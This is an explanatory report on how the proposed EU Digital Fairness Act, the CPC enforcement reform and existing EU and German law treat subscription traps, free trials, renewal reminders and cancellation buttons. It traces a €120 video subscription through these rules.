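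The two sides are closer on overlapping laws. ACT wanted the Act to clarify how the EU's various digital and consumer laws fit together, and Domínguez de Olazábal also thinks the relationship between the general ban, existing consumer law and the DSA needs clarifying. The proposed text partly clarifies it. The DSA's ban on manipulative design excludes practices covered by the 2005 directive, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, and the European Commission proposes that future references to that directive be read as references to the new Act. A platform's cancellation flow for consumers would then seem to fall under Article 10 instead of the DSA. Stating this explicitly would prevent disputes between traders and authorities about which law applies.

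The academics' main concern is how the blacklist will be updated to cover new tactics. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add entries by delegated act, without a full new law. If companies responded to the ban by inventing a new obstacle to cancelling online, the Commission could blacklist it fairly quickly. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but object that it covers only digital practices, and they want it to extend to the whole blacklist. If a gym made members cancel at the front desk, for example, the Act's general rules against unfair practices would still apply, but adding a new offline tactic to the list would take an amendment by Parliament and Council.

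The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that an outright ban might count as an essential element of a law, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature. The Commission could answer that Parliament and Council would already have adopted the general ban and that new entries only spell out what it covers. That answer is reasonable for a design that is nearly always manipulative. It would be less persuasive for a ban on all retention offers, because some of them benefit the customer and a blacklist entry would give the trader no chance to show this.

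Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the proposal more broadly for leaving people to protect themselves against designs that companies test and profit from. Her main target is addictive features, which companies could leave on as long as they provided an off switch. The criticism applies only partly to cancellation, because the customer is usually the right person to decide whether a subscription should end. But the termination button does not help customers who have forgotten that they are paying, and at renewal the Act would give them only a reminder.

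## Who would enforce the Digital Fairness Act, and when it would apply

If the DFA became law and enforcement stayed as it is now, only national authorities could punish the video service for hiding its termination button and sending no renewal reminders, even if it did so in all 27 member states. The Commission helps those authorities coordinate cross-border cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The Commission therefore proposed a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation (CPC Regulation), COM(2026) 1120, on the same day as the DFA. It would replace the current CPC Regulation of 2017 and let the Commission investigate and fine traders in the largest cases.

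### Why the Commission chose a regulation

One reason for replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation is to reduce the differences between its 27 national versions. The other is enforcement, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as more important, citing recital 5 of the proposal.

The EU Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a video service misleads customers in Germany and Spain today, it breaks each country's national law, but the European Commission has no rule of its own to enforce. A regulation binds companies directly, which is why the Commission calls replacing the directive with a regulation a "legal precondition" for central enforcement.

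Officials were already discussing this in April 2026. *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes one as saying that the Commission might make the 2005 directive's rules directly applicable so that it could enforce them in the biggest cross-border cases. *EU regulators seek more powers to enforce consumer protection laws* (Newman, 2026) reports that a week earlier, a senior Commission official had argued for powers to fine traders and suspend digital platforms. The Commission's announcement in November included the fines but did not mention suspensions.

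The need for directly applicable rules also limits what the Commission could do about subscriptions. The CRD would remain a directive, so national authorities would still enforce the 14-day right of withdrawal. They would also enforce the CRD amendments in a third proposal, COM(2026) 1110. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) says these include clearer rules on leaving a digital media subscription within the withdrawal period. If the video service skipped the confirmation at the end of a trial and obstructed withdrawal, the Commission could pursue the first breach but might have to leave the second to national authorities.

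### Which cases the Commission could take

Article 30(4) of the DFA would give the Commission power over "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current CPC Regulation defines these as practices that harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states (18 countries), together representing at least two thirds of the EU's population (about 300 million people). If the new regulation keeps this threshold, the Commission could act against a video service that fails to send reminders throughout the EU. If the service did so only in Spain, Portugal and Italy, the case would stay with those countries' authorities.

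Many well-known subscription services use much the same website in every country, so a single bad cancellation page could meet the threshold. The Commission would then have more eligible cases than it could handle. EUbusiness describes the new powers as meant for large-scale cases with a major impact on consumers, which suggests the Commission would concentrate on big companies.

National authorities would handle the rest, with timelines for the key steps in cross-border cases and better coordination of penalties. Euroconsumers' *A Quantum Leap for European Consumer Enforcement* (2026) argues that the current system often produces "fragmented, delayed, and contradictory national responses" to the same infringement. Its examples include complaints about Ryanair and a dispute over hand luggage, so they are only indirect evidence about subscriptions. But delay is especially costly with automatic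 renewals, because each extra year a case takes can bring the trader another €120 from every customer who has forgotten the service.

Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU who cooperates with the authorities. This would help against established American or Chinese companies, but much less against the short-lived websites in ECC-Net's casework, since a seller that plans to disappear within weeks is unlikely to appoint anyone.

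### How large a fine could be

Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a trader up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The existing rule for coordinated national cases would stay, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. It requires each country to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover data is unavailable.

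The table applies these limits to two invented companies. The global company earns a fifth of its turnover in the countries where it broke the rules, while the European company earns all of its turnover there.

| | Global service | European service |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €10 billion | €100 million |
| Turnover in the countries concerned | €2 billion | €100 million |
| Maximum Commission fine (6%) | €600 million | €6 million |
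| Lowest permitted national maximum (4%) | €80 million | €4 million |

The Commission's maximum fine for the global service is seven and a half times the national maximum, mostly because the Commission would count worldwide turnover. For the European service, it is only one and a half times the national maximum. Countries may set a maximum above 4%, and any authority can impose a fine far below its maximum.

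If a million of the global service's customers each paid €120 for a year they would have cancelled if reminded, the service would gain €120 million, more than the €80 million fine. A €600 million fine would be five times the gain, but a company that saw only a one-in-five chance of receiving it would expect to roughly break even on average. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) warns that powerful traders often treat fines as a cost of doing business, and suggests that compensation claims or blocking access to a platform can be more effective.

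### What a breach would mean for the customer

Under the general ban in the 2005 directive, an authority has to show that a trader fell short of professional diligence and that its conduct was likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. The video service could dispute both points by saying that it explained the renewal clearly at sign-up, and that most customers watch films every week and would have stayed anyway.

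Article 5(4)(c) makes a breach of the digital fairness chapter unfair in itself. If the subscription articles belong to that chapter, neither argument would help the video service, because the authority would only have to show that the service owed the customer a reminder and did not send one.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this also links the new duties to the remedies for unfair practices. Since 2022, the 2005 directive has required member states to let consumers harmed by such practices claim compensation and, where relevant, get a price reduction or end the contract. National law sets the conditions for these remedies.

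The €120 would be easiest to recover if the customer never agreed to extend a free trial, because there would be no paid contract.

A customer whose subscription renewed without a reminder would have a harder time getting compensation. The missing reminder would be unfair whether or not it affected them, but they would probably still have to show that it cost them money. That would be easier for someone who had not opened the app for eight months, and could plausibly say they would have cancelled, than for someone who watched two films a week, although the frequent viewer might still be able to end the contract early. A customer who gave up because they could not find the termination button would need some evidence of having tried, such as a screenshot or an email to customer service.

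Few people would go to court over €120, but a 2020 directive lets consumer organisations bring representative actions, in which one organisation claims redress for many people. That directive covers breaches of the 2005 directive, and because references to the 2005 directive would carry over to the DFA, representative actions should remain possible. If one succeeded for all one million customers in the example, the video service would have to repay €120 million on top of any fine.

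### What would happen to national subscription rules

The 2005 directive is a full harmonisation law, so within its scope member states may not give consumers more or less protection than it does. In 2009 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep a general ban on combined offers, which tie one product to another. Such offers were not on the directive's blacklist, so Belgium could prohibit them only case by case. The DFA would carry over the directive's substance, and its subscription articles would probably also block stricter national rules.

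This effect would apply only within the Act's scope, and most contract law falls outside it. The table sorts the main kinds of national rule by whether they fall within that scope.

| National rule | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum contract length, or a right to leave a renewed contract at short notice | Survives | Contract law |
| Stricter rules on renewing insurance | Probably survives | Exception for financial services |
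| Different date or channel for the renewal reminder | Probably displaced | The Act has its own reminder duty |
| National cancellation button | Probably displaced where the Act's button applies | The Act has its own button |
| Right to leave without penalty if the reminder never came | Unclear | A contract remedy for breach of a duty in the Act |
| Confirmation at the end of a €1 trial | Unclear | The Act covers only free trials |

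The exception for financial services comes from the 2005 directive. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that it would remain, along with the exceptions for immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions.

Consumers in countries with detailed rules could lose some protection. If national law sets an exact time for sending a reminder and the DFA requires only a reminder in good time, their right would become vaguer. National rules on cancellation buttons may also cover contracts that the European rule does not, such as a gym membership signed on paper. Whether countries could keep that wider coverage depends on whether the DFA regulates online cancellation as a whole or only for contracts concluded online.

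A customer's right to end a contract without penalty because they received no reminder is harder to classify. A trader could argue that it is an extra punishment for breaking a European rule, and a customer could reply that it only determines when a contract ends. The customer's argument looks stronger, since the current directive does not affect contract law and lets member states set the conditions for remedies.

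Full harmonisation could also prevent member states from closing the gap if Parliament and Council left €1 trials out of the Act. A country that required customers to confirm such trials might be going further than EU law allows. It could present the requirement as a rule about how contracts are formed, but a trader would have good reason to challenge that in court. Covering these trials in the Act itself would be safer.

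### Where Parliament, governments and lobby groups stand

Members of the European Parliament have so far argued mainly about addictive design. The Parliament's consumer protection committee discussed the proposal on 9 November, two days before the Commission published it. According to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, warned at the meeting that an off switch for addictive features would become another cookie banner. The Social Democrats want such features off by default. Christel Schaldemose, a Social Democrat, said most people can be deceived online, and Jeannette Baljeu of the liberal group Renew took a similar view.

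The reactions that The Brussels Times collected, including one from the Belgian Christian Democrat Liesbet Sommen, also concern addictive design and, for the Social Democrats and Greens, dynamic pricing. The subscription rules may pass more easily than other parts of the Act, but silence about them in the first weeks is weak evidence, because groups usually reveal their detailed positions only when they table amendments. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) lists five disappointments with the draft, none of them about subscriptions. Writing on 2 December, Meineck calls the general ban on dark patterns ambitious but says much will depend on whether authorities can enforce it effectively.

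Agence Europe's *EU27 call on Commission to strengthen consumer protection against misleading online practices* (2026) reports that on 26 February 2026, before they had seen a text of the Act, ministers from all 27 countries called for more protection online. In their conclusions, they recognised a need to address "existing regulatory gaps". An earlier drafting document from the Council of the EU includes one delegation's marked-up version with the word "possible" before "existing", so at least some of the discussion was about how certain those gaps were. That version lists dark patterns among the problems, but not subscriptions. The ministers' general support does not commit any government to the Commission's trial or renewal rules.

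Consumer organisations support both proposals. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) lists complex cancellation processes among the problems the DFA should solve. BEUC also expects the new CPC Regulation to give a larger role to organisations that alert authorities to infringements. In June, BEUC and ECC-Net had asked for more structured cooperation between such organisations and the authorities in *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation* (2026). The organisations' complaint files could show an authority that a problem in one country exists in 20 others.

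Retailers prefer the enforcement reform to the Act. EuroCommerce's *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (June 2026) asked for faster procedures, a stronger mandate for the Commission over certain EU-wide infringements, and a way to temporarily suspend sellers' access to the EU market. After the European Commission published its proposals, EuroCommerce and two other retail associations accepted a stronger Commission role as long as its powers are clearly defined and proportionate. They object to the Act's compliance costs and cite their own 2024 study, which found existing law largely adequate against dark patterns. Their members benefit from enforcement because they compete with non-EU sellers that ignore the rules, but they would have to pay to comply with new duties.

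The technology industry association CCIA Europe also supports better cross-border cooperation but warns of an "enforcement maze", with several authorities overseeing similar practices under different laws. Peters (2026) sets out the association's objections in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* but concedes that a regulation might reduce differences between member states. The association also fears that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to switch on two-step login. This is a reasonable drafting concern, and an exception for security warnings would resolve it without weakening protection for people trying to cancel.

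Online platforms that sell subscriptions face a real risk of not knowing which law applies. According to Busch and colleagues, laws such as the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the DFA where they overlap. But the Digital Services Act's design ban does not apply to practices covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and would not apply to those covered by the DFA, so each law could defer to the other.

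### From proposal to application

Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. Each first works out its own position, which Parliament does through committee amendments, and their negotiators then settle the differences with the Commission's help. The Act would enter into force after its adoption and publication, and under Article 40 it would apply 12 months later.

Busch and colleagues cite a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. To apply on 1 January 2030, it would have to enter into force by 1 January 2029, a little over two years after the Commission proposed it. The Digital Services Act took about 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the DFA would enter into force in October 2028 and apply a year later. If it applied only from January 2030, someone who started the video service's trial in December 2026 and forgot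 about it could by then have paid for three years, or €360.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that requires businesses across the consumer internet to redesign their interfaces. This criticism is fair for the Act as a whole, but the subscription rules need less work. They mainly require a button, two messages and a confirmation screen, and traders in countries that already require a cancellation button have built part of this. Parliament and Council could give businesses longer for the difficult parts and keep the 12 months for subscriptions.

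The Commission could fine anyone over a subscription trap only once both the DFA and the new CPC Regulation apply. If the DFA applied first, national authorities would have to enforce it without the Commission's 6% fines. Sibony and colleagues expect a regulation to help cross-border enforcement, particularly if the CPC reform accompanies it.

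## EU-wide rules already in force

The DFA may not apply before 2029 or 2030, and until then the video service's customer must rely on existing law. The most useful is the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD), which specifies what the service must show before the sale, what the order button must state and how long the customer has to withdraw from the contract. It is much less helpful to a customer who first notices the subscription in month five.

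### What the customer must see before ordering

Article 6 of the Consumer Rights Directive (CRD) requires an online trader to state the total price, the contract's duration and, if the contract renews automatically or has no end date, the conditions for ending it. For a subscription, the total price means the cost per billing period and, if the rate is fixed, the monthly cost too. For example, a video service that charges a fixed €120 a year must also state the monthly cost of €10.

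Article 8 also requires the trader to show the price, the duration, the conditions for ending the contract and any minimum commitment clearly and prominently, directly before the customer places the order, so a link to the terms and conditions is not enough. The trader must then confirm the contract in a form the customer can keep, such as an email.

The order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous. If it doesn't, the contract does not bind the consumer. In Fuhrmann-2 (2022), a case about a hotel booking made through Booking.com, the EU Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is.

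The Court extended the rule in 2024 in Conny. A tenant had used an online service to reclaim rent and owed it a fee only if it succeeded. The Court held that the button must state a duty to pay even when that duty depends on a condition. A free trial looks similar, because the customer owes €120 only if they fail to cancel. If the comparison holds, a button marked "Start free trial" does not bind the customer to a paid subscription. Neither case involved a free trial, so a trader could still contest this.

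All these duties apply when the customer signs up. They don't protect someone who reads "€120 a year after 14 days", presses a correctly worded button and then forgets about the subscription.

### The right of withdrawal and its exceptions

CEJE (2023), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva, notes that the 14-day right to withdraw in Article 9(1) applies unless one of the directive's explicit exceptions does. Customers who expressly asked for the service to start at once owe a share of the price for the time before they withdrew.

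Traders have tried to make that share large. The dating site Parship charged a customer about €393 of a €524 annual fee after she withdrew within four days. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the trader must normally calculate the share in proportion to time, so six days of a €120 annual subscription would cost about €2.

A trader that does not properly explain the right of withdrawal gives the customer up to 12 extra months to use it, according to *Last chance saloon* by the law firm RPC. The customer may also owe nothing for what they have already used. Paulic's *A consumer who has withdrawn from an off-premises contract is exempt* reports a ruling to that effect on a contract made away from the trader's premises, and the CRD's rule on these costs also covers online contracts. If the video service had never mentioned the right, a customer could probably withdraw in month eleven and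 recover the full €120. A trader can avoid this strong remedy by including one standard paragraph explaining the right.

The exceptions to the 14-day right of withdrawal matter more in practice, and they differ for services and digital content. With a service, the customer loses the right only once the trader has performed the whole contract, and only if the customer agreed to this beforehand. A trader can't fully perform a one-year service contract in 14 days, so an annual subscriber keeps the right for all 14 days.

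For digital content such as a film download, the right of withdrawal can end as soon as supply begins. Under a paid contract, this happens only if the consumer has expressly consented to the early start and acknowledged losing the right, and the trader has confirmed this.

It is hard to tell which rule covers a streaming subscription. According to the recitals of a 2019 directive that amended the CRD, the digital content exception suits a single act of supply, such as one video file, while a provider's continuous involvement points to a service. In cases of doubt, the rules on services should apply. On that reading, the video service could not end the right of withdrawal on day one by having the customer tick a box. Yet Inside Privacy found such waivers common in streaming, so many companies either read the law differently or expect few customers to challenge the waivers.

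### The Sofatutor judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled on free trials in a case involving Sofatutor, which runs online learning platforms for school pupils. A first subscription was free for 30 days, and customers could end it at any time in that period. Otherwise it became a paid subscription, which renewed for a fixed term unless the customer ended it. Sofatutor told customers about the right of withdrawal when they signed up.

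An Austrian consumer organisation sued. *CJEU rules on the right of withdrawal in the subscription economy* (2023), a post on a European consumer law blog, names it as the Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI). VKI argued that customers should be able to withdraw when they book the trial, again when it becomes a paid subscription, and again at every renewal. Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the CRD gives customers those further rights to withdraw.

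On 5 October 2023 the Court ruled that, in principle, a customer does not get a second right of withdrawal when a free trial becomes a paid subscription. The customer has one such right, which starts when they conclude the contract. It exists because someone buying at a distance cannot examine the product first. If the trader explained the later price at the start, the customer has had the information and the time to test the service, and the move from free to paid only carries out what the contract already provided for.

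The reasoning is consistent with the directive, which counts the 14 days from the conclusion of the contract. But it makes the right of withdrawal almost worthless to customers on free trials. A parent could already leave at no cost during Sofatutor's 30 free days, and the right expired about two weeks before the first charge. This is the best argument for ECC-Net's proposal to start the withdrawal period with the first charge.

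According to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, there is an exception. The customer can withdraw again if the trader did not explain clearly, comprehensibly and explicitly that the subscription would cost money after the free period "and/or" what the total price would be. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies conditions for withdrawing from subscriptions* mentions only the total cost. The difference would matter if the video service wrote "paid subscription starts on day 15" in large letters but hid the €120. It is safer for a trader to state both the start of payment and the total price prominently.

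A customer who qualifies for the exception may also be able to argue that the order button was defective, because a trader that hid the price has probably broken the order rules in Article 8 too. Withdrawal is simpler because it needs no reason, but it has a deadline. The button argument has no 14-day limit, but the customer may have to prove what the button looked like months earlier, and few people take a screenshot of a sign-up page.

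The judgment favours traders who give customers the correct information at the outset. The law firm Hamlins advises in *Automatic renewal subscriptions* that these traders need not remind customers that a trial is about to expire or offer a right of withdrawal again at renewal. The DFA's active acceptance rule would change that for free trials.

Lawmakers could also have followed VKI's approach. RPC contrasts the judgment with planned UK rules that would give customers a new withdrawal period after a free trial and again when a subscription renews. Under such a rule, a customer of the video service who noticed the €120 charge on a bank statement a week later could still get most of it back. A customer could also watch a series in the first paid week and then leave, but the trader could limit its loss by charging for the days used.

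### The withdrawal button

Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes customers having to search for forms, draft emails or find their way through customer support to use their right of withdrawal. Directive 2023/2673 addresses this by adding Article 11a to the CRD. The directive deals mainly with financial services sold at a distance, but Edwin Coe's *The EU's new withdrawal button* explains that lawmakers deliberately extended this article to every online contract with a statutory right of withdrawal.

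The withdrawal button has been mandatory since 19 June 2026. Traders must offer it in mobile apps as well as on websites (De Smedt, *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*). The requirement also binds traders outside the EU that target EU consumers (Heywood, *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*).

To use the withdrawal function, a customer opens it, enters or confirms their name, the contract details and an address for the reply, then presses a second button to confirm. The trader must promptly send a receipt with the date, time and content of the statement (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Right of withdrawal online, the mandatory button arrives*). The receipt could prevent many disputes, since a customer who withdrew in the last hour of the withdrawal period can prove they did so in time.

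Customers can still withdraw by form or email, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. A trader therefore cannot reject a withdrawal just because the customer emailed it instead of using the withdrawal button.

The trader has to keep the withdrawal button available only while the customer can still withdraw. Someone who decides in month five that they no longer want a video service has no right of withdrawal, so the service does not have to offer them the button. Keeping the button available for longer would not solve this on its own, because by then the customer needs to cancel, and national law mostly governs cancellation.

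The everyday use of "cancel" obscures this limit. ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026) uses the word in its title for what is legally withdrawal, and Edwin Coe also describes a way to "cancel the contract". Subscribers who read this wording could reasonably expect the button to work in the fifth month of a subscription.

Traders don't have to provide the withdrawal button if the customer has validly waived the right to withdraw from a contract for digital content. Companies that want to avoid the new duty therefore have another reason to ask for a waiver at sign-up, which makes the uncertainty over streaming subscriptions more important than it was before June.

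Because the button comes from a directive, it also depends on national legislation. Shortly before the deadline, Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported that France and Germany had written it into their laws, while Belgian companies were still waiting for a final text.

### The companion proposal to amend the CRD

Alongside the DFA, the Commission proposed COM(2026) 1110, which would amend the CRD and the ePrivacy Directive (the EU's law on privacy in electronic communications) with the stated aim of simplification. For subscriptions, EUbusiness mentions only the clearer rules on leaving a digital media contract within the withdrawal period. The other CRD change it lists, shorter information before repeat in-app purchases, would hardly affect an annual film subscription.

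"Clearer" rules could favour either subscribers or streaming companies. Before the proposal came out, Osborne Clarke reported that the Commission was considering "rebalancing" the right of withdrawal for audio and video streaming. Streaming companies understandably complain about people who sign up, watch what they want and then withdraw. The law could confirm that the right exists and make customers pay for the days they used. Or it could end the right once viewing starts, which would write the disputed waiver into law and leave many subscribers with no withdrawal button.

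The European Commission says the amendments reduce traders' administrative burdens "while maintaining consumer protection". This makes the first solution somewhat more likely, although the Commission is describing its own work. Nothing in these accounts suggests a second withdrawal period at the first charge, so the Sofatutor rule would probably still apply.

SMEunited (2026), an association of small businesses, considers the simplification measures insignificant compared with the DFA's new duties. Like News Media Europe, it wants existing rules enforced first. It also asks that any new duties focus on the platforms and business models that create the risks. This is sensible because a craftsperson who sells single items through a web shop, for example, has no subscribers who would need reminders.

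### Unfair practices, unfair terms and platform design

Three other EU laws reach parts of a subscription trap that the CRD does not.

The UCPD has the widest reach because it applies before, during and after a sale. It covers both a misleading advertisement for a free trial and an obstructive cancellation page. Article 9 treats onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as a sign of an aggressive practice. European authorities relied on the directive to obtain Amazon's 2022 commitments on Prime. But the European Commission acknowledges that lawmakers designed the directive before subscription-based digital services became part of the market. It does not specifically require traders to send reminders or provide a cancellation button.

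Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the customer did not negotiate individually does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes automatic extension of a contract where the deadline for objecting is unreasonably early. If the video service required notice six months before the end of the year, a customer who missed the deadline would have a good argument that the extension term did not bind them.

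That does not make automatic renewal unfair in itself. A deadline one day before renewal would be hard to challenge, even if every consumer forgot it. Courts also cannot use this directive to rule that €120 is too much for the service if the price term is plain and intelligible. And because the directive covers only contract terms, it does not stop a website from offering a fair right to cancel and then hiding the link.

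Article 25 of the Digital Services Act addresses the problem most directly. It lets the Commission issue guidelines on several design practices, including making a service harder to end than to subscribe to. But it exempts most small platforms. It also excludes practices covered by the UCPD, so it adds little protection against obstructive cancellation pages, even on large platforms.

### The €120 subscription under current law

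The length of the trial determines whether the customer can undo the first charge. The day of sign-up does not count towards the 14-day withdrawal period, so a customer who signs up on day one can withdraw until the end of day 15. The table assumes that the provider explained everything correctly and that the customer has not validly waived the right to withdraw.

| Length of free trial | First charge | Last day to withdraw | Time to react to the charge |
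|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 8 | Day 15 | About a week |
| 14 days | Day 15 | Day 15 | A few hours |
| 30 days | Day 31 | Day 15 | None |

A longer free trial leaves the customer with less protection once they start paying. If the trial lasts 30 days, the right of withdrawal expires before the first charge, even if the trader uses no tricks.

With the 14-day trial, a customer who checked their bank account on day 15 could press the withdrawal button that evening. They would owe about 33 cents for the first paid day and get the rest back. A withdrawal period that ends on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday runs until the end of the next working day, so someone who signed up on a Saturday would have until Monday night, two days after the charge. Few customers are likely to know this, and a card payment may take more than two days to appear on a statement.

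Someone who notices on day 20 no longer has the right to withdraw or access to the withdrawal button. They can stop the next renewal, but they have already paid for the year. If the cancellation page is confusing, they can complain to an authority under the UCPD, but that will rarely solve their problem quickly.

On day 380, the service charges the customer another €120. Under the Sofatutor judgment, the customer gets no new withdrawal period if the original information was clear, even though they may have read it more than a year earlier. They would have a better case if the button on day one had been labelled only "Start free trial", because they might then never have owed either payment.

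## National rules in Germany, France and Italy

If the video service explained the renewal properly at sign-up, EU law gives the customer no simple way to recover the second €120, but national law often does. Suppose the customer notices the charge on day 400. In Germany, they could end the contract a month later and would owe about €16 for the second year, whether or not the service had sent a reminder. In France, they would owe about €7 if the service had sent no reminder, but the full €120 if it had.

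### Germany's one-month limit on renewals

Until 2022 a German gym could use standard terms that renewed a membership for another year unless the member gave three months' notice. Section 309 no. 9 of the Civil Code bans such terms in contracts concluded since 1 March 2022. A first term of up to two years is still lawful. After that the contract can continue only for an indefinite period, and the customer must be able to leave at any time with at most one month's notice.

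For the video service's customer, this is much like the one-month right that BEUC wants for the whole EU, and it is stricter than the DFA's renewal rule.

If the service's terms still provided for a full extra year, the customer would probably not owe any of the second €120. German courts disregard an unlawful standard term rather than reducing it to the longest version the law allows, so the contract would end after the first year.

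The limit might also help customers who take free trials. If the terms say that a trial "extends" into a paid year, the customer can argue that the paid year is a renewal and cannot bind them for more than a month at a time. The trader would answer that there is only one contract, which starts with a free period, as the EU Court of Justice viewed Sofatutor's subscriptions. The outcome could depend on how the terms are worded.

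Many companies were slow to change their terms. In October 2023 Germany's regional consumer organisations published a joint check of renewal and notice clauses, which found unlawful ones at one company in seven. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Jeder siebte Anbieter nutzt rechtswidrige AGB mit unzulässigen Klauseln* (2023) puts the sample at over 800 companies, while Verbraucherzentrale Thüringen's *Marktcheck* (2023) puts it at about 1,000. A company can still make money from an invalid clause, because customers who read that they are bound for another year will usually believe it.

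Some old clauses stayed in use much longer. In December 2025 the higher regional court OLG Karlsruhe (2025) barred a gym from using a 12-month renewal clause with three months' written notice. The gym's form referred to terms dated July 2021. The court gave a default judgment because the gym did not contest the case, so the ruling is evidence of how long such a clause can stay in use but settles no point of law.

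In April 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, held void a streaming service's clause that delayed cancellations by customers who had paid with gift cards. PwC's *Streamingdienst* reports that a cancellation could take about 39 months to take effect. Under the ordinary rule for services paid for monthly, notice by the 15th ends the contract that month. The court could see only one interest on the service's side, which was to avoid carrying unused credit for a long time.

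### How the German cancellation button works

Section 312k of the German Civil Code has required a cancellation button since 1 July 2022. The law firm Härting's *Cancellation button even for one-off payments* describes a two-stage process in which the customer first presses a button marked "Verträge hier kündigen" ("Cancel contracts here"), then one marked "jetzt kündigen" ("Cancel now"). Other wording is lawful only if it is equally clear.

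The first button must lead directly to a confirmation page. There the customer gives their name, the contract they are cancelling, the date it should end and an address for the reply. If they are cancelling early for good cause, they also give the reason. The second button sends the cancellation. The customer must be able to save the cancellation with its date and time, and the trader must immediately confirm electronically what it received and when, and the date the contract ends. If the customer gives no end date, the contract normally ends on the earliest possible date.

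Under the German rule, the video service with the seven-click process could not put its login, survey and two offers between the first button and the confirmation page. A customer could submit a cancellation in two clicks, with a short form between them. The German rule also specifies several details that accounts of the DFA's termination button leave open, including the label and the confirmation.

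The duty does not apply to financial services, or to contracts for which the law requires a stricter form of cancellation than a plain written message, according to the statutory text in *Kündigung von Verbraucherverträgen im elektronischen Geschäftsverkehr* (2022), a document from the fitness industry association DSSV.

If the button or the confirmation page is missing, the customer can cancel at any time without a notice period. A customer who cancels the €120 annual plan after five months would ordinarily be bound until the end of the year, but in this case can leave at once and claim back about €70 for the remaining seven months.

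Scheuch and Makowski (2025), in *„Kündigungsbutton“-Pflicht auch bei einmaliger Leistungspflicht des Verbrauchers?*, point out two weaknesses in this special right to cancel. It hardly matters where the customer could leave at short notice anyway, and the trader can end it by repairing its website, even after the customer has signed up. It is therefore safer for the customer to cancel before complaining. In theory, customers could also claim damages for the months they kept paying because they found no cancellation button, but Scheuch and Makowski think such claims are realistic only if courts make them much easier to prove.

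### Three disputes about the button at the Federal Court of Justice

The BGH first had to decide which contracts need a cancellation button. The retailer OTTO sold a one-year benefits programme, OTTO UP, that gave customers free delivery and other advantages. Customers paid €9.90 once, and the contract ended automatically. The appeal court in Hamburg had ruled that no button was needed, because the customer knew the whole cost from the start and could not fall into a cost trap.

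On 22 May 2025 the BGH disagreed, holding that the contract was a continuing one because OTTO had to keep providing the benefits, even though the customer paid only once. Delay could also cost the customer money, since someone who validly cancels midway may be able to reclaim the unused part of the fee, which shrinks every week. The official headnote, which Wichering (2025) reprints, covers recurring deliveries of goods as well as services.

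Scheuch and Makowski think the court's treatment of the word "trap" can be criticised, because a trap normally catches people unawares and a buyer of OTTO UP could see exactly what they would pay. They still agree with the result. A customer who pays €10 a month for a fixed year can also work out the total at the start, so the Hamburg court's reasoning would have exempted a large share of ordinary subscriptions from the cancellation button requirement. They would also apply the ruling to "lifetime" subscriptions, which some language courses and VPN services sell for a single payment. This seems right, since a trader could otherwise avoid the button by collecting the year's fee in advance.

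The next dispute concerned the gym chain FitX, which showed customers who were cancelling online a notice about pausing their contract instead. In September 2025 the appeal court in Düsseldorf dismissed a consumer organisation's claim over the notice, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt zu Fitnessstudio-Kündigung im Netz*. On 16 July 2026 the BGH ruled that customers must be able to cancel without distraction, as n-tv's *Online-Kündigung beim Fitnessstudio muss ohne Ablenkung möglich sein* (2026) reports.

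This makes German law stricter on pause offers than the DFA's blacklist, which would probably allow a single honest offer. The German approach will slightly disadvantage some customers. For example, a gym member with a broken leg might prefer a pause to a cancellation but may not know that the gym offers one. The gym could still mention the option in the email confirming the cancellation, when it can no longer prevent the customer from leaving.

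The third case began in 2023, when testers for a consumer organisation registered in the app of a company that rents out electric scooters and bicycles. They looked at its monthly passes, found no cancellation button and booked nothing. The organisation sued in August 2023 and lost in three courts, the last of them the BGH on 21 October 2026.

It did win an important point. The company had argued that an app is not a "website", the word used in section 312k, because the newer law on the withdrawal button expressly mentions apps. The court instead defined "website" by its function, as any graphical interface through which people exchange contract data online, reasoning that app users need an easy way to cancel as much as other customers do (quoted in Albrecht (2026), *BGH*).

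The organisation lost because the cancellation button is generally required only once the customer has a paid, ongoing contract (Pfitzer, 2026, *Kündigungsbutton erst nach Abo*). The testers had supplied personal data and a means of payment but had not agreed to pay for a pass. The court also thought that showing the button too early might make people believe that registering alone had committed them to a contract.

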